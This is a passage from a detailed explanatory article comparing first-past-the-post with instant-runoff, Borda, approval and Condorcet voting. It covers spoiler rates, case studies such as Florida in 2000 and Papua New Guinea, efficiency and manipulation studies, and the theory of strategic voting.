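| Third beats both others; runner-up beats leader | Runner-up and third | Leader |
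| Circle: leader beats runner-up, who beats third, who beats leader | Runner-up | Runner-up |
| Circle: leader beats third, who beats runner-up, who beats leader | Third | Leader |

The 100 voters belong in the third row. A leads, B is the runner-up and beats both of the others, and C beats A.

With three candidates, either method has a spoiler exactly when its winner is not a Condorcet winner. Under first-past-the-post, this happens whenever the leader would lose head-to-head to either of the others. Under instant-runoff voting, it happens only if the Condorcet winner comes third on first preferences, or if there is no Condorcet winner because each candidate would lose head-to-head to one of the others. First-past-the-post has a spoiler in both of those cases, and also when the Condorcet winner comes second on first preferences. So in three-candidate races, instant-runoff voting cannot have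 spoilers more often than first-past-the-post, whatever the voters' preferences.

In a three-candidate race under instant-runoff voting, the candidate with the fewest first preferences is never a spoiler. That candidate is eliminated first, and the final count is then the same as if they had never stood. This removes the kind of spoiler that bothers people most, a minor candidate with no chance of winning.

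Stronger candidates can also be spoilers. In the earlier variation, where 27 voters rank B first and 33 rank C first, C beats A in the final count. If A had not stood, B would have beaten C by 67 to 33, so A is a spoiler despite leading on first preferences. Something similar happened in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009, although FairVote's *Defining the spoiler effect* disputes the label. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots, is reasonable to object that few people would call a front-runner a spoiler in everyday language. But whatever A is called, B's supporters lose because another losing candidate stood.

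### How often spoilers occur

Miller's result makes it possible to calculate spoiler rates from older work on how often each method elects the Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson's 2023 paper used two standard models of random preferences. In one, every way of dividing the electorate among the six possible rankings is equally likely. With a large electorate, a Condorcet winner then exists with probability 15/16. When one exists, first-past-the-post elects that candidate with probability 119/135, and instant-runoff voting with probability 523/540. Multiplying each method's probability by 15/16 and subtracting the result from one gives a spoiler rate of 17.4 per cent for first-past-the-post and 9.2 per cent for instant-runoff voting.

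The other model draws each voter's ranking independently and at random. The rates are then higher, at about 31 and 12 per cent, because the three candidates almost tie in a large electorate and small differences decide the result.

Real elections are seldom so close. McCune and Wilson (2024) found much larger gaps between candidates in Scottish ballots than in any of their simulations, so the percentages above are poor forecasts. They do correctly show which method has fewer spoilers. The 2023 paper also examined 170 American municipal and state-wide elections, and Miller reports that it found spoilers considerably less common under instant-runoff voting across its various methods and data.

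A later project by the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy compared first-past-the-post with a range of other methods, using about 4,000 real elections with ranked ballots, roughly half of them political, and millions of simulated ones. It found that instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods were the least susceptible to spoilers. The next section discusses a separate count of spoilers in 444 real elections.

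Miller's own figures cover 2,642 constituency contests in England, held under first-past-the-post at the five general elections from 1992 to 2010. Nearly all were effectively between Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. Spoilers occurred in 11.3 per cent of the contests and would have occurred in 4.6 per cent under instant-runoff voting. Labour candidates were spoilers in 6.2 per cent of contests, Liberal Democrats in 3.6 per cent and Conservatives in 3.0 per cent. The pairs of mutual spoilers were always neighbours on the political spectrum, and 88 per cent of them were Labour and the Liberal Democrats.

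The rate of spoilers depended heavily on the third candidate's strength. Miller found none under first-past-the-post where that candidate had less than about 7 per cent of the vote. Between about 10 and 25 per cent, spoilers appeared in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of contests, and in still closer races in well over half. This supports the qualified defence that first-past-the-post rarely has spoilers where two candidates dominate.

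These are estimates, because British ballots don't record second preferences. Miller inferred them from national surveys and applied the same pattern to every constituency. He also had to treat each vote as a true first preference. Some voters had probably already abandoned a favourite who seemed unable to win, which would hide some of the vote splitting.

### Florida in 2000

The best-known spoiler is Ralph Nader, the Green Party's candidate for US president in 2000. The official result in Florida was 2,912,790 votes for George W. Bush, 2,912,253 for Al Gore and 97,488 for Nader. Bush won the presidency by winning the state by 537 votes.

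Nader's total was about 180 times the margin, but this doesn't show what his supporters would have done without him. The political scientists Michael Herron and Jeffrey Lewis investigated this in *Did Ralph Nader Spoil Al Gore's Presidential Bid?* (2007), using records of about three million Florida ballots. The records kept each anonymous voter's choices together, so Herron and Lewis could use Nader voters' choices in other races to estimate which major party they leaned towards.

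Nader's supporters were less Democratic than most people had assumed. Herron and Lewis estimated that if these supporters had voted in a race without him, at least 40 per cent would have chosen Bush and about 60 per cent Gore.

That was still far more than Gore needed. If all 97,488 Nader voters had split 60 to 40 between Gore and Bush, Gore would have gained about 19,500 votes on Bush. At the same split, he would have won even if only about 2,700 of them had voted. On these estimates Nader was a spoiler, and the election belongs in the second row of Miller's table, with Gore as the runner-up who beats each of the others head to head.

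Herron and Lewis stressed that this was true only because Florida was so close. Almost anything that moved a few hundred votes could have decided the result. In Palm Beach County, for example, a confusing ballot layout led more than 2,000 Gore supporters to vote by mistake for Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party.

The margin alone is a poor test of whether a candidate was a spoiler, as New Hampshire shows. RepresentUs (2022), another reform group, notes that Nader's vote exceeded Bush's margin there too, and that winning the state would also have made Gore president. But Bush won by 7,211 votes, and Nader received 22,198. Gore would have needed about two-thirds of Nader's votes to win, so a split like Florida's would have left Bush the winner.

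Vote splitting can hurt either party. Cervas and Grofman, in *Why Donald Trump Should Be a Fervent Advocate of Using Ranked-Choice Voting*, used survey data to estimate the second choices of third-party voters in 2020. They concluded that Trump probably would have won Arizona and Georgia if the Libertarian candidate, Jo Jorgensen, had not run. Joe Biden would still have won the presidency without those two states.

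### Papua New Guinea

In Florida, one minor candidate affected a contest between two strong ones. Papua New Guinea used preferential ballots before independence and first-past-the-post for general elections from 1977 to 2002. Its elections had dozens of candidates per seat, many of whom relied on the votes of their own clan.

Winners' vote shares fell very low. In 1992 one candidate won a seat with 6.3 per cent of the vote. In 2002 nearly 2,900 people stood for 109 seats, about 26 per seat, and more than half of the winners had less than 20 per cent. A candidate whose clan voted as a block could win without support from anyone else. Candidates could also benefit from sponsoring an extra candidate from a rival's clan to split the rival's vote.

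First-past-the-post let these candidates win on these shares without showing any wider support. They may still have been the right winners, since someone with 10 per cent might also have been the second choice of most other voters. The ballots recorded no second choices, so we can't tell from the results.

Parliament replaced the system with limited preferential voting, a form of instant-runoff voting in which voters rank exactly three candidates. The first general election under the new system was in 2007. A winner now needs a majority of the ballots still in the count. Winners' final totals have been larger than under the old system but have usually fallen short of half of all valid votes. With 25 or 30 candidates and only three rankings, many ballots are exhausted before the final count.

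The number of candidates fell slightly after the reform, to about 2,760 in 2007, but rose to more than 3,400 in 2012. The increase makes sense, since a ranked ballot gives similar candidates less reason to withdraw.

Supporters also hoped that candidates would seek second and third preferences outside their own clans and that elections would become less violent. The political scientist Benjamin Reilly had argued in *Democracy in Divided Societies* (2001) that the preferential ballots used before independence encouraged this kind of cooperation. The 2007 election was calmer than the 2002 election, when voting failed in six Southern Highlands seats, but the government also deployed far more security forces in 2007. The 2022 election was again very violent. The new ballot changed how much support a winner needs, but there is only weak evidence that it made politics more peaceful.

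### Pressure on candidates to withdraw

Vote splitting affects who stands as well as who wins. In 2019 the Brexit Party withdrew from all 317 British constituencies that the Conservatives had won at the previous election, to avoid splitting the pro-Brexit vote. Green-Armytage calls this strategic exit, in which a candidate who would lose leaves the race so that someone they prefer wins. In strategic entry, a candidate who will not win joins the race for the same purpose.

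Green-Armytage used simulated elections to estimate how often each method rewards these moves. He placed 99 voters and a varying number of candidates at random in a space of four political issues. Voters voted sincerely, and both voters and candidates preferred candidates closer to them. He then checked whether any single losing candidate could produce a winner they liked better by withdrawing. The table gives the percentage of elections in which at least one could.

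| Candidates standing | First-past-the-post | Instant-runoff voting | Two-round system | Borda count | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 43.4 | 15.1 | 26.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 35 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 64.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

First-past-the-post is the most vulnerable to strategic exit, regardless of the number of candidates. Its disadvantage against instant-runoff voting is large in races with an ordinary number of candidates but almost disappears with 35. Minimax, the Condorcet method in the table, does far better because leaving the race can help a losing candidate only if there is no Condorcet winner.

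The Borda count has the opposite problem, because new candidates can help their own side by entering. In 13.9 per cent of elections with two candidates standing and 35 others able to join, one of the outsiders could gain by entering. The figure was 3.0 per cent under first-past-the-post, where new candidates mostly take votes from those they resemble and so seldom help their own side.

The simulation leaves out candidates whom others back to split a rival's vote. In the 2024 US presidential race, Republican operatives worked to get the left-wing candidate Cornel West onto ballots in competitive states, while Democrats helped some right-leaning minor parties. First-past-the-post rewards this tactic, which resembles the use of decoy candidates in Papua New Guinea.

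If fear of splitting the vote keeps candidates out, counting spoilers in past elections understates the harm because it misses people who never stood. It is also hard to show that a different ballot brings them in. The Electoral Reform Research Group's *Insights from Maine and Other States Brief* compared 12 competitive federal races in 2020 and found Maine, which used ranked ballots, more open to new parties and candidates than states with first-past-the-post or runoffs, but Maine is only one state and the races were all in one year. New America's *Candidates and Campaigns* reviewed the claim that ranked ballots change who runs and concluded only that it was possible and needed more study.

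An article in Good Authority on New York City's 2021 primary argued that reforms encouraging more candidates to run may also make it more likely that the winner gets less than half of the vote.

### Do primaries solve the problem?

Defenders of first-past-the-post can reply that parties exist partly to prevent vote splitting. Green-Armytage describes American primaries as organised strategic exit, in which people with similar views agree to run one candidate and ask the others to stand aside. If B and C belong to the same party and its 60 supporters hold a primary, B wins by 33 to 27 and then beats A by 60 to 40. This elects the Condorcet winner without changing the ballot, and voters face a simple final choice between two candidates.

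This works well when all the similar candidates belong to one party and accept its decision. Nader was not a Democrat, so the Democratic primary could not remove him. Most of England's mutual spoilers also came from separate parties. Labour and the Liberal Democrats could have agreed to put up one candidate in each constituency, but many of their supporters would then have had no candidate from their own party.

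Primaries can also move vote splitting to an earlier stage, because many use first-past-the-post and have more candidates than the general election. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) gives the 2016 Republican presidential primary as a possible case. Donald Trump won against a divided field, although John Kasich might have satisfied the most voters. This example is less certain than the Florida one because the contest ran for several months and candidates dropped out along the way.

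Even a primary between two candidates can eliminate the one with the broadest support. If 33 of the party's 60 supporters prefer C and 27 prefer B, C wins the nomination and then beats A by 60 to 40. A's 40 supporters also prefer B to C, so B would have beaten C by 67 to 33 across the whole electorate, but they had no vote in the primary.

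## How often first-past-the-post elects a weaker candidate

In the example of 100 voters, first-past-the-post elects A although 60 of them would rather have B. One example can't show whether such results are common. To find out, researchers need a definition of the best candidate and many elections in which they know what voters think of every candidate.

Condorcet efficiency is how often a method elects the Condorcet winner in elections that have one. Nearly all political elections have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 98.7 per cent of 1,070 Scottish council elections.

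Utilitarian efficiency is how often a voting method elects the candidate who gives voters the most total satisfaction. Satisfaction, which economists call utility, is a number that measures how much a voter would like a candidate to win.

The Condorcet and utilitarian yardsticks can disagree. Suppose A's 40 supporters score A 10 out of 10, B 1 and C 0, while the other 60 voters, who see little difference among the three, give their favourite 6, their second choice 5 and A 4. A then has the highest total, with 640 points to B's 373 and C's 327, even though B is the Condorcet winner. If A's supporters instead give B 7 and the other 60 give A 0, B leads A by 613 points to 400. No voter's ranking has changed, so first-past-the-post elects A in both cases, and it picks the utilitarian winner in the first only by luck.

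Utilitarian efficiency accounts for how much voters care, but it is harder to measure because ordinary ballots do not record satisfaction. Researchers have to get satisfaction data from surveys or use assumed values.

### Where the elections come from

Most of this research follows Samuel Merrill, who used simulated elections to compare voting methods in *A Comparison of Efficiency of Multicandidate Electoral Systems* (1984). Merrill drew partly on earlier work by Robert Weber, who had assigned each voter a random level of satisfaction with each candidate.

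Generating preferences at random is still the simplest way to simulate elections because it requires no data. But it can produce unrealistic elections, such as the near-ties that inflated one of McCune and Wilson's spoiler rates.

Merrill also used a spatial model, the kind Green-Armytage used to study strategic exit, in which voters are more satisfied with candidates closer to them on the issues. The model produces similar candidates who compete for the same voters, as in real elections, but it leaves out differences in competence or honesty, which voters of all opinions may agree on. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) notes that such differences tend to prevent circles, so a purely spatial model may produce too many.

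Holliday and Pacuit returned to Merrill's subject in *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited* (2024), using spatial models with various numbers of dimensions to estimate the expected voter satisfaction with each method's winner. Unlike utilitarian efficiency, this measure counts electing a much weaker candidate as worse than electing a slightly weaker one. They also set out several ways of combining voters' satisfaction, including a simple sum.

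A third source of evidence is people's ratings of real candidates, or of something similar. Jeremy Hansen built seven-candidate elections from Yahoo! users' ratings of musical artists, with about a hundred times as many voters as earlier studies. The results for first-past-the-post, the Borda count and range voting closely matched those from Merrill's simulations. This is some evidence that Merrill's findings did not depend on the details of the simulation, though people may rate musicians differently from politicians.

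### Fifty-four methods compared

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) tested 54 voting methods on three-candidate elections from six sources: a German survey, an American survey, a one-dimensional spatial model, an eight-dimensional spatial model, and the two models of random preferences that McCune and Wilson used to estimate spoiler rates.

The Politbarometer, a German survey, has asked people to rate leading politicians about once a month since 1977. Green-Armytage and colleagues used 610 of these surveys, typically with about 1,000 respondents and 11 politicians. They treated every possible set of three politicians in a survey as an election, with the respondents who had rated all three as the voters. They took each rating as a measure of how satisfied the voter would be if that politician won. A survey with 11 politicians yields 165 elections,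 and all the surveys together yielded 126,637.

They assumed that everyone voted sincerely. Under approval voting, this meant that voters approved every candidate they rated at or above their own average rating for the three candidates. The table gives the results for nine of the methods, as percentages of elections.

| Method | Elects the candidate with the most total satisfaction | No group of voters can manipulate the result |
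|---|---|---|
| First-past-the-post | 90.3 | 77.5 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| Borda count | 95.4 | 62.3 |
| Approval voting | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Minimax | 95.2 | 84.6 |
| Condorcet winner, or instant-runoff winner if there is none | 95.2 | 98.0 |
| Range voting with the original ratings | 100.0 | 18.1 |
| Range voting with each voter's ratings stretched to the full scale | 95.5 | 70.3 |
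| One ballot drawn at random | 51.8 | 100.0 |

First-past-the-post failed to elect the best candidate in 9.7 per cent of elections, compared with about 5.5 per cent for instant-runoff voting and just under 5 per cent for the Borda count, approval voting and the Condorcet methods. Only three of the 54 methods did worse than first-past-the-post: drawing a ballot at random, electing the candidate with the fewest last places, and a close variant of the second.

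Range voting gets a perfect score by definition, because its ballots are the same ratings that define satisfaction. Its advantage almost disappears when voters rescale their ratings so that their favourite gets the maximum and their least favourite the minimum.

Green-Armytage and colleagues also varied the number of points for a second place, which helps explain the result. First-past-the-post gives one point for a first place and none for a second. When a second place earned a tenth of a point, efficiency rose from 90.3 to 91.6 per cent. It reached 94.1 per cent at three-tenths of a point and peaked at 95.4 per cent at half a point, which is the Borda count. It then fell to 87.7 per cent when second places counted as much as first places. Second choices therefore contain useful information about which candidate is best, which first-past-the-post doesn't use.

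Another variant elected the Condorcet winner if there was one and used first-past-the-post otherwise. Its efficiency was about 95 per cent, so nearly all of first-past-the-post's shortfall came from elections in which it did not elect the Condorcet winner.

The result also holds beyond German politicians. In all six sources, efficiency rose when second-place rankings were given some weight and fell when they were given too much. The American survey provided only 847 elections, from ten presidential years, but its efficiency scores for the 54 methods correlated at 0.946 with the German scores. The results changed little when the researchers measured how much of the available satisfaction each winner provided.

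The ratings are still an imperfect measure, because adding them up assumes that they are comparable, and one person's high rating may express a weaker feeling than another's. Some of the sets of three probably contain politicians from the same party who would never have stood against each other. Both problems affect every method in the table, but contests between party colleagues may especially disadvantage first-past-the-post because colleagues split votes.

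Two other studies reached similar conclusions using a spatial model designed to match the statistical pattern of votes in actual elections. *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2014) compared 14 methods and found that first-past-the-post was among the three that tended to perform worst, especially with many voters. *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2014) looked at ties and nine kinds of paradox, and found that the same three methods tended to do worst. Tideman and Plassmann used the same basic approach in both studies, and Tideman also worked on the study of 54 methods, so these are not three independent confirmations.

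### Resistance to manipulation

First-past-the-post does better on the table's other measure. Green-Armytage and colleagues counted an election as manipulable if the voters who preferred a losing candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots together. The election with 100 voters is manipulable under first-past-the-post, because the 60 who prefer B to A could all mark B.

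In the German data, no group of voters could gain by voting insincerely in 77.5 per cent of elections under first-past-the-post, compared with 71.9 per cent under approval voting and 62.3 per cent under the Borda count. A contest between two strong candidates shows why the Borda count has the lowest figure. Suppose 52 voters rank B, A, C and 48 rank A, B, C. B wins under first-past-the-post, and A's supporters cannot change the result. Under the Borda count, B has 152 points and A has 148. If A's supporters insincerely rank B below C, B falls to 104 points and A wins. Approval voting has a similar weakness, because voters who approve both strong candidates can withdraw their approval from the one they like less.

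The Borda count and approval voting choose better candidates than first-past-the-post if people vote sincerely, but they more often give people an opportunity to gain by voting insincerely. The efficiency scores assume sincere voting, so they are less reliable predictions for methods that are easy to manipulate.

Instant-runoff voting has no such trade-off. It scored higher than first-past-the-post on both measures and resisted manipulation in 98.0 per cent of elections. Moving a rival to the bottom of a ballot has no effect while the voter's favourite is still in the count. Minimax also beat first-past-the-post on both measures. Green-Armytage and colleagues recommended the method in the table that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant-runoff voting, because it resisted manipulation as well as instant-runoff voting did and was slightly more efficient.

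The manipulation scores show only what is possible. A group may not know that it could change the result, may fail to coordinate, or may face opponents who respond with their own strategy. The scores also don't account for how difficult each strategy is. Ranking a strong rival below someone worse is riskier and takes more planning than deserting a candidate who can't win. First-past-the-post may therefore have less of an advantage over the Borda count in practice than in the table.

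### Real ranked ballots

Elections with ranked ballots allow a more direct test, since researchers can count the same ballots in several ways. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, by Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, does this for 521 single-seat elections, 452 of them political and 69 held by trade unions and similar organisations. For first-past-the-post, it counts only the first preference on each ballot. It also tests Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

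All the methods chose the same winner in 85.4 per cent of the elections. The next table shows how often each method elected the Condorcet winner, leaving out the 1 per cent of elections without one.

| Method | 452 political elections | 69 other elections | All 521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-past-the-post | 92.7 | 81.8 | 91.3 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Borda count | 95.6 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
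| Baldwin's rule | 94.2 | 86.4 | 93.2 |

First-past-the-post failed to elect the Condorcet winner in about 45 elections, and instant-runoff voting failed to in about 8. Baldwin's rule would have elected the Condorcet winner every time if all voters had ranked every candidate, but many did not.

These figures support the modest defence that first-past-the-post usually elects the same person as the alternatives would. The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues also found strong agreement among first-past-the-post, instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and Condorcet methods in real elections, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods*. Thought experiments and simulations had long suggested that the methods were irreconcilable.

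But many elections are too one-sided to test a voting method. The 521 include Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won easily after his last rival had withdrawn. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) found that 228 of a similar collection of 421 American elections had a candidate with a majority of first preferences. Such a candidate is always the Condorcet winner and always wins under first-past-the-post. If the same proportion applies to Calia and colleagues' elections, first-past-the-post failed to elect the Condorcet winner in about 19 per cent of those without a majority candidate, and instant-runoff voting failed in between 3 and 4 per cent.

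Results can vary considerably depending on which elections researchers choose and how they treat unranked candidates. Calia and colleagues found that first-past-the-post and the Borda count agreed in 89.4 per cent of elections. Fox and Bruyns cite an earlier study of American elections in which first-past-the-post and one version of the Borda count agreed in only about 76 per cent.

Calia and colleagues also looked for spoilers in 444 elections by removing one losing candidate at a time. They found 29 under first-past-the-post, or about one for every 15 elections, compared with 8 under the Borda count, 5 under instant-runoff voting and none under Baldwin's rule. The procedure misses cases in which several minor candidates together make someone lose, so it probably understates vote splitting in crowded races.

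The 2016 vote for the Cy Young Award, given to the American League's best pitcher, shows how these differences come about. Of the 30 baseball writers who voted, 14 ranked Justin Verlander first and 8 ranked Rick Porcello first, so Verlander would have won under first-past-the-post. But the 16 writers who didn't rank Verlander first all ranked Porcello above him, and Porcello won the award.

Burlington's 2009 election for mayor is better known as a failure of instant-runoff voting, which elected Bob Kiss although Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. First-past-the-post would have elected Kurt Wright, who had the most first preferences but lost head-to-head to both Montroll and Kiss.

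First-past-the-post sometimes does better than a more complicated method. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, James Bray had the most first preferences and was the Condorcet winner, with 51 per cent against his closest rival. The Borda count would have elected that rival by 39,518 points to 39,424, because the rival had more second preferences than Bray and appeared on about 200 more ballots.

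The largest study of this kind, by the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, judged instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods unlikely to elect "weak" or "fringe" candidates. The Fulcrum's *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*, an article favourable to reform, reports that first-past-the-post performed worst. According to Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, the researchers called a winner "fringe" if the winner's Borda score fell too far below the election's highest, and they tried nine cut-offs.

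More than half of the institute's roughly 2,000 political elections were Scottish council contests, most of which fill several seats. Parties in these elections often put up more than one candidate, which would be foolish under first-past-the-post. Counting only first preferences therefore makes first-past-the-post look worse than it would be in a real single-seat election. To address this, the researchers also analysed versions of the ballots with one candidate per party.

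### Electing the least popular candidate

A method might often fail to elect the best candidate but still reliably avoid electing the worst. Unlike instant-runoff voting, first-past-the-post can elect a Condorcet loser, but there are other ways to define the worst candidate.

McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, examined four definitions of the least popular candidate in three-candidate elections. This could be the candidate with the lowest Borda score, the most last-place rankings, the least total satisfaction, or the lowest total under Bucklin voting, which adds second preferences to first preferences if nobody has a majority.

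They mainly studied instant-runoff voting, and found that it seldom elected any of these candidates. In a model where every division of voters among the six possible rankings of three candidates was equally likely, it elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score 1.8 per cent of the time and the one with the most last places 6.4 per cent of the time. They also examined 401 real American elections, after reducing each to three candidates and filling in incomplete ballots. Instant-runoff voting elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in one of them.

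The exceptions were polarised electorates, which McCune and Wilson simulated by placing most voters in separate clusters, with few in between. In one such model with two political issues, instant-runoff voting elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 12.1 per cent of elections. It elected the candidate who gave voters the least total satisfaction in 2.7 per cent, and that figure rose to 21.2 per cent when about a third of voters ranked only one candidate.

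McCune and Wilson compared instant-runoff voting with first-past-the-post and found that first-past-the-post was much more likely to elect the candidate who gave voters the least total satisfaction. In some highly polarised electorates, however, first-past-the-post did well relative to instant-runoff voting at avoiding the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

An example with 100 new voters and three candidates shows how this can happen. L is on the left, M is on the moderate right and R is further right.

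| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | L | M | R |
| 24 | M | R | L |
| 27 | R | M | L |

M is the Condorcet winner, beating L by 51 to 49 and R by 73 to 27. Instant-runoff voting eliminates M for having the fewest first preferences, a failure called centre squeeze, and R then beats L by 51 to 49. The Borda scores are 124 for M, 98 for L and 78 for R, so instant-runoff voting elects the candidate with the lowest score. First-past-the-post elects L, the only candidate on the left, because M and R split the right's votes. L's 49 first preferences also put it ahead of R in the Borda count.

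By this definition, first-past-the-post elects the better candidate. But L is the Condorcet loser, losing to both M and R by 51 to 49, and has the most last places. So in this example first-past-the-post does better than instant-runoff voting on one definition of the worst candidate and worse on two others. Neither method elects M, whom every voter ranks first or second.

### How far to trust the ranked-ballot results

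Calia and colleagues' data come from elections in which people knew they could rank several candidates. With only one vote, some might have chosen a candidate other than their first preference, as C's 27 supporters could in the original example. Similar candidates might also have agreed that only one would stand. Counting first preferences ignores both possibilities, so it may exaggerate how often first-past-the-post elects a weaker candidate. However, voters can misjudge who has a chance and abandon a candidate who would have won.

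Incomplete rankings have the opposite effect. In 430 of the elections, an average of 41.8 per cent of voters ranked only one candidate, and only 26.4 per cent filled in the whole ballot. If every voter ranked only one candidate, all the methods would elect the first-past-the-post winner, so some of the agreement between them is due to missing rankings.

In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) simulated this effect with American survey data, measuring how far each winner was from the median voter. With complete rankings and four candidates in a polarised version of Alaska's electorate, the instant-runoff winner was on average 36 per cent further from the median than the Condorcet winner. When voters left distant candidates unranked, the gap between the methods almost disappeared in most states. It narrowed because incomplete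 ballots made it much harder for candidates near the median to win under a Condorcet method, not because instant-runoff voting did better. The Condorcet winner according to the ballots may therefore not be the candidate whom voters would prefer in every one-to-one contest, and both methods can elect the same poor candidate.

Voting methods also disagree mostly in close elections. Calia and colleagues found that instant-runoff voting and Baldwin's rule disagreed mostly when the gap between the two highest Borda scores was small. If two candidates have nearly equal support, electing the wrong one does less harm. But first-past-the-post can make larger mistakes. In Burlington, it would have elected Wright, although voters preferred Montroll to Wright by 56 per cent to 44.

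Miller's estimates for English constituencies are a useful check because they are based on votes actually cast under first-past-the-post. In three-candidate races, a spoiler occurs exactly when the winner is not a Condorcet winner. Miller's spoiler rates of 11.3 per cent for first-past-the-post and 4.6 per cent for instant-runoff voting are therefore comparable to the failure rates of 8.7 and 1.6 per cent in Calia and colleagues' elections. Miller had to estimate second preferences, while Calia and colleagues had to guess how people would have voted with a single mark. Despite these different weaknesses, both sets of results suggest that first-past-the-post elects someone other than a Condorcet winner in roughly one contest in ten, and that instant-runoff voting does so less than half as often.

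## Strategic voting and the pull towards two parties

How often first-past-the-post elects a weaker candidate depends partly on whether people vote sincerely or strategically. In the example of 100 voters, 40 rank the candidates A, B, C, 33 rank them B, C, A and 27 rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins, even though 60 voters prefer B to A. If enough of C's supporters vote for B instead, B wins. Strategic voting of this kind can partly make up for the ballot's failure to record voters' lower preferences. It also takes votes from third parties, which helps explain why countries with first-past-the-post tend to have two large parties.

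### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Voters can sometimes gain by voting strategically under any reasonable method. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in 1973 and 1975. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024), a set of lecture slides, states the theorem for methods that choose a single winner from voters' rankings. Suppose there are at least three candidates and each of them wins under some set of rankings. If no voter can ever get a better result by submitting a false ranking, the method is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

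The theorem applies only when at least three candidates can win. With two candidates, majority rule is not a dictatorship, and nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. A rule that ignored all but two candidates and held a majority vote between them would also be immune to strategy, but the others could never win. The theorem also does not cover methods that use chance. If officials drew one ballot at random to decide the winner, every voter would do best to name their true favourite, though few people would want to choose a president that way. Approval ballots are not rankings, but a more general result in Gibbard's paper covers them. A voter with a favourite and a tolerable second choice cannot always decide whether to approve both without guessing how others will vote.

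The theorem applies to first-past-the-post and all its serious rivals, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. It shows that under each method there is at least one situation in which one voter could gain by voting strategically, but not how often such situations arise, how much the voter stands to gain, or whether an ordinary person would notice. The manipulation scores from the German surveys measure only how often they arise, and only for groups of voters acting together. The main strategy under first-past-the-post is unusually easy to see, because a voter only needs to know which candidates have no chance.

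### When it pays to desert a favourite

One vote changes the result only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, analysed strategic voting in terms of the chances of such ties, which political scientists call pivot probabilities. To find out what a vote for a candidate is worth, a voter takes each rival in turn and multiplies two numbers: the chance of a decisive tie between the candidate and that rival, and how much more the voter would like the candidate to win. The value of the vote is the sum of these products:

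value of a vote for k = sum over every rival l of p(k, l) × (u(k) − u(l))

Here p(k, l) is the chance of a decisive tie between candidates k and l, and u is the voter's satisfaction, or utility, if a given candidate wins.

Another voter, in a different election, values a win by A at 10, by B at 6 and by C at 0. A is well behind in the polls. The voter puts the chance of a decisive tie between B and C at 0.01, and the chance for each of the other two pairs at 0.001.

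| Vote for | From a tie with A | From a tie with B | From a tie with C | Value of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.001 × (10 − 6) = 0.004 | 0.001 × (10 − 0) = 0.010 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.001 × (6 − 10) = −0.004 | – | 0.01 × (6 − 0) = 0.060 | 0.056 |
| C | 0.001 × (0 − 10) = −0.010 | 0.01 × (0 − 6) = −0.060 | – | −0.070 |

A vote for B is worth four times as much as a vote for A, so the voter votes for B instead of A. Voting for C, the candidate the voter likes least, can never help.

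The chances affect the voter's choice only through their relative sizes. If all three were a thousand times smaller, the voter would still choose B. If all three were equal at 0.001, a vote for A would be worth 0.014 and a vote for B only 0.002, so the voter would stay with A. The choice also depends on how much the voter values B. With the original chances, a voter who valued B at 2 instead of 6 would do better to stay with A (0.018 against 0.012), even though A is far behind. Only voters who value B at more than 2.5 would do better to switch.

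*Who votes more strategically?* (Eggers and Vivyan 2019) makes this calculation for real British constituencies, using election results and the typical size of forecasting errors to estimate the chance of each tie. In Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, the Conservative narrowly beat the Liberal Democrat, and Labour was a distant third. Eggers and Vivyan put the chance of a tie between the leading two at about 8 in 100,000 and the chance of any other tie at practically zero. Labour supporters there who preferred the Liberal Democrat to the Conservative therefore had a clear reason to vote Liberal Democrat. The choice was harder in Colne Valley, where the Conservative won but Labour finished close behind the Liberal Democrat, and either might have caught the winner. Labour supporters there should have switched if they liked the Liberal Democrats nearly as much as Labour, but not if they disliked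 them nearly as much as the Conservatives.

No voter in the sample could expect to gain more than about 0.0008 points, on a scale from 0 to 10, by voting strategically. Few voters are likely to calculate their expected gain, and Eggers and Vivyan do not claim that they do. A voter who follows a rule of thumb or a friend's advice can end up casting the same vote as one who does the calculation.

### Why the majority may fail to unite

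The calculation treats the chances of ties as fixed, but those chances depend on how everyone else votes. Myerson and Weber define a voting equilibrium as a result that matches the expectations voters acted on. The same set of preferences can have several equilibria.

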